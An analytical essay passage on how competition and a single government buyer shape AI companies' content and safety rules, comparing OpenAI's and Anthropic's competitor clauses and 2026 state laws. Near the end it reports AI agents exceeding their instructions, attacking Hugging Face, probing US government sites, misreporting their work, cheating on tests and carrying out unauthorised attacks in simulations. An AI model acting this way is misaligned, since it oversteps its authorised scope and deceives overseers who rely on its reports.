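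The wording of OpenAI's contract is weaker, though. It forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the Pentagon's own policy decides how far the limit extends. OpenAI says the contract fixes the policies as they stood when it signed, but the published passages give the date of the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons only in a sentence about testing. That could matter because a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March, after a weekend of criticism, OpenAI added wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including through data bought from brokers, and excludes intelligence agencies such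 as the NSA.

Google accepted the term "any lawful government purpose" in April. The Next Web reports that Google confirmed the deal one day after more than 580 employees signed a letter against it. In 2018, a staff revolt had led Google to end its part in Maven. Google kept its internal ethics review after dropping its published promise, and in February it left a $100 million contest to build drone swarms following one such review.

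In May, sixteen weeks after Hegseth's memorandum, the War Department announced the full list of companies that had agreed to "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle (2026) confirmed the deal in nearly the same words. The department cared little about the Grok scandal when it made the agreement with xAI. Hegseth had announced plans to put Grok on military networks in January, while regulators were opening their investigations.

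### How one large buyer pulls rules together

A single buyer can make its suppliers' rules alike by offering them all the same contract. In Holzinger and Knill's terms, this is imposition, and it can happen even if the suppliers ignore one another. But it is much stronger when the suppliers have rivals.

Suppose three AI companies each earn $200 million a year from the same ministry, and each would give up $300 million to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. The ministry now demands that they allow every lawful use. If one company refuses and the others sign, the ministry builds the weapons with the others' models, and the company that refused has lost $200 million and prevented nothing. If all three refuse, the ministry has to accept the limit or do without their models. Each company would therefore rather have all three refuse than all three sign, but each has good reason to sign. When Hegseth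 remarked on his many other vendors, Anthropic could infer that others would sign if it refused.

The companies could try to refuse together, but American competition law makes that risky, as it did for the lawyers who boycotted court-appointed cases over fees and for the advertising agencies. A court might treat a joint refusal over weapons differently because it would not be about price, but few general counsels would want to take that risk. OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic.

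A penalty for refusing adds to the pressure to agree. A company that refused would otherwise lose only the contract, worth at most $200 million over two years in Anthropic's case, but with the penalty it may lose other customers too. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label.

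The pull weakens when a supplier has something the others lack. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and Lin noted that the government was still discussing sensitive work with the company's newer model, Mythos. Buyers can also ask for too much. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause under which its terms would override suppliers' own safety policies. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sold a document tool to the veterans' department. The firm would have to vouch for the AI company behind the tool, whose standard terms it has no power to change. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that by June the agency had backed away from its demand for "any lawful Government purpose".

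### The three sequences compared

| | Sexual content | Minors | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Looser, then stalled | Stricter | Looser |
| First mover | xAI, July 2025 | Character.AI, December 2024 | OpenAI, January 2024 |
| Followers | OpenAI announced a plan and shelved it | OpenAI and Meta | Google in 2025, then eight suppliers on one set of terms |
| Main holdout | Microsoft | None among the companies sued | Anthropic, on two uses |
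| Deciding force | Risk to minors, and objections inside OpenAI | Lawsuits and state laws | One buyer |

The first two sequences were connected because OpenAI needed to tell adults from teenagers both to sell erotica and to protect minors. An error rate it could accept for study settings was too high for pornographic chats. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths made each mistake more serious, and they probably did more to stall the adult mode than any rival's restraint.

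OpenAI's record does not fit easily with a general race toward looser rules. Between September 2025 and March 2026, it tightened its rules for teenagers, dropped its plan to loosen them for adults and accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused. Each time, it took the position favored by whichever party could do it the most harm on that issue.

Staff objections had very different effects at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI employees who disliked the erotica plan had investors and outside advisers on their side, and the company lost little by shelving a product that had never earned anything. At Google, the 580 signatories were asking the company to turn away a customer that had just punished another company for refusing it.

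The military terms may also be the easiest to reverse. A later defence secretary could write a stricter clause into the standard contract, and eight suppliers would have to adapt again within months. No single official could undo the protections for teenagers so quickly, because they depend on state laws and on families' right to sue.

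## AI safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

Some AI companies' safety frameworks address the fear that competition will drive safety standards down. These frameworks usually match dangerous abilities a model might have with the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause tying its safeguards to rivals' conduct, and in February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its framework around the same problem.

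The frameworks spread from company to company. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top". The evidence of copying is better here than for most content policies. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI notes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria.

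### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by substantially helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and for a Critical model it requires safeguards during development too.

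The competitor clause applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
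- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." The condition stops OpenAI from becoming looser than the rival, but OpenAI can be only slightly stricter and still meet it. The second condition also becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless. If a rival's model already explains how to make a weapon, a second model that does so adds less danger than the first.

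Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have released. The four conditions do not apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Under OpenAI's framework, a rival's release does not change which models count as dangerous, at least for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, so it can still rate a model High even if that model is no more useful to a terrorist than its competitors.

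### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Until 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). If it could not build the safeguards, it would have to stop, whatever its rivals did. But in a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures.

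Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone cannot get a result they could get together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

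Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards were beyond any single company. RAND, a research institute, had judged that meeting its highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible".

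Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was close to being tested. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic presents the timing as a virtue because it changed the rule before reaching the levels at which it expected to fail.

The new framework separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic also sets public goals and grades itself on them, but they are not hard commitments. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

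### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic attached an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table gives the wording of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
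| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

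A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Until then, only the third scenario can apply.

OpenAI's clause lets it do less if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's commitments require it to do more if it is ahead or its rivals are careful. But the first two commitments don't apply in the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, a close race with one careless competitor. In that race, Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its rivals are not all careful. It says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, which is much weaker than the old promise.

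A separate part of the framework lets Anthropic go ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry by arguing that its own models add relatively little. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected the decision and describe what it has done to press governments to act. If the argument played a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay stricter than the loosest rival.

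### Similar language at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. It did not set conditions like OpenAI's.

Meta's framework of the same month has no clause of this kind, but rivals can still affect it. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. On a natural reading, a model no longer meets that description once a competitor releases another with the same ability, so the rule would loosen without anyone invoking an exception. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

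### Three firms and three rules

Suppose three AI firms are scored on how strict their safeguards are. Larch and Maple score 10, and Oak scores 4. These scores are invented, and no company's safeguards reduce to a single number. Larch and Maple would save money by loosening their safeguards, and the table shows how much three different rules would let them loosen.

The first rule resembles OpenAI's last condition and lets a firm drop to one point above its loosest rival. The second resembles Anthropic's second scenario and requires a firm to match its strictest rival, but only if every rival scores at least 8. The third always requires a score of at least 8. Oak follows none of these rules.

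| Rule for Larch and Maple | Lowest score allowed while Oak is at 4 | Lowest score allowed if Oak rises to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay one point above the loosest rival | 5 | 10 |
| Match strong rivals if all are strong | No limit | 10 |
| Never go below 8 | 8 | 8 |

While Oak is careless, the floor protects the most. The first rule lets the two careful firms, Larch and Maple, fall to 5 even though neither has copied the other, and the second doesn't restrain them at all. If Oak improves, the two conditional rules hold Larch and Maple at 10, while the floor lets them slip to 8. Conditional rules therefore work best in an industry that is already careful, where they matter least.

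Defenders of competitor clauses would say the table omits the customers a firm can lose by following a strict rule. If users are evenly divided among the firms at first, the average user ends up with safeguards of about 4.7 under the first rule and about 6.7 under the floor. The average under the floor falls as users leave for Oak, but Oak would need about 83 percent of all users before the floor did worse than the first rule. A small loss of customers would not justify abandoning the floor, but a pause long enough to put Larch and Maple out of business would.

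The average is also the wrong measure for some dangers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the loosest firm, so if Oak's model is good enough, all three rules leave that person facing safeguards of 4. This is the best argument for OpenAI's clause, but it doesn't apply to a model that causes harm by itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the possibility that another company might have been careless too did not reduce the harm. For that kind of risk, each firm's own safeguards matter, and OpenAI's second condition should seldom be met.

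### Whether conditional promises are worth having

Critics object that a promise that lapses when a competitor breaks it restrains a company only when keeping it requires little sacrifice. Some competitor will usually have weaker safeguards, and the company making the promise decides whether they are weak enough to count. Anthropic's rewrite adds to this doubt. Its old promise led it to build stronger protections against biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at a cost it called reasonable. But it dropped the promise when it expected the next steps to be much more expensive, and outsiders may reasonably expect it to do the same with the new commitments.

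Defenders reply that a unilateral pause gives the lead to the least careful firm, so keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe. They can also argue that nobody benefits from a promise that a company would break under pressure. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, mostly agrees. On balance, GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice. It values the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

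GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Newton's argument that a first mover gives others cover may apply more strongly to Anthropic than it did to Musk, because Anthropic has a reputation for caution. A company that loosens its safety framework can say that even Anthropic found such promises unworkable, while companies that loosened their content rules after X could expect people to compare them to X.

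The disagreement depends partly on how quickly a careless firm would catch up if a careful one stopped. A three-month pause would lose the careful firm some revenue and little else if it led by a year, but would put it behind if it led by three weeks. Anthropic's first scenario reflects this reasoning by requiring a delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead. But a company competing for customers has good reason to think its lead is small.

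### What companies did in 2026

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because the clause requires an announcement. It is weaker evidence that rivals' conduct had no influence on OpenAI, since its safety group can consider that conduct without invoking the clause.

OpenAI's public decisions that year went the other way. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity itself. On 7 August it had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyberattack capabilities. Its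 framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped much of the work but let some continue under new controls, so whether it fully followed its own rule is debatable.

In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and described stronger safeguards for its release in *Path to Astra*. Later that month it halted training again, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

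On 28 September 2026, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

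OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest case of a leading AI company holding back a finished model alone while its competitors kept selling theirs. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the delay was short. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

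The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep an expensive safeguard its rivals lacked. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, especially for businesses, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to act as well as a safety one. It was also under pressure from lawmakers after a summer of incidents. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale, although Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the day of the announcement that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

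Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make it. Jackson argues that Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and that Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business have strong reasons to rush past safety concerns to catch up. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its rivals. In its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for collective action among the leading companies, backed by governments. On 30 November it proposed shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable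 AI* (2026). OpenAI did not say where the first threshold would be or what evidence developers would need to pass it.

Anthropic likewise wants outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety arguments. The two companies' frameworks therefore rest on similar reasoning, and both companies say they would accept stricter rules if their rivals had to follow them too. A company can safely say this while no such rules exist. Supporting a specific bill that cost them money would better test their sincerity.

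### What the state laws fix

Three American states have made some parts of these frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

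These laws require a company to have a framework and make it public. They largely let the company decide how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply, how strong those safeguards are and whether a rival's conduct can change them. A company that lowered its safeguards under a published competitor clause could say it was following its framework. In California, it could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

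The clauses may fall outside the documents that companies write for regulators. Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the California law and the EU's code of practice, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own practices, including those that go beyond the law. A regulator could enforce a company's compliance document but have much less authority over its other framework.

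The laws could still make conditional promises work better. Anthropic's second scenario requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which would be hard to get if competitors published nothing. Published frameworks, incident reports and audits would supply some of that evidence, and OpenAI could use the same information to check whether a rival had weaker safeguards.

Audits might also lead companies to promise less, as the prospect of audits seems to have done with the EU's disinformation code. AI companies that expect audits in Illinois from 2028 have a similar reason to replace firm commitments with goals, and Anthropic's framework already includes public goals that are not firm commitments.
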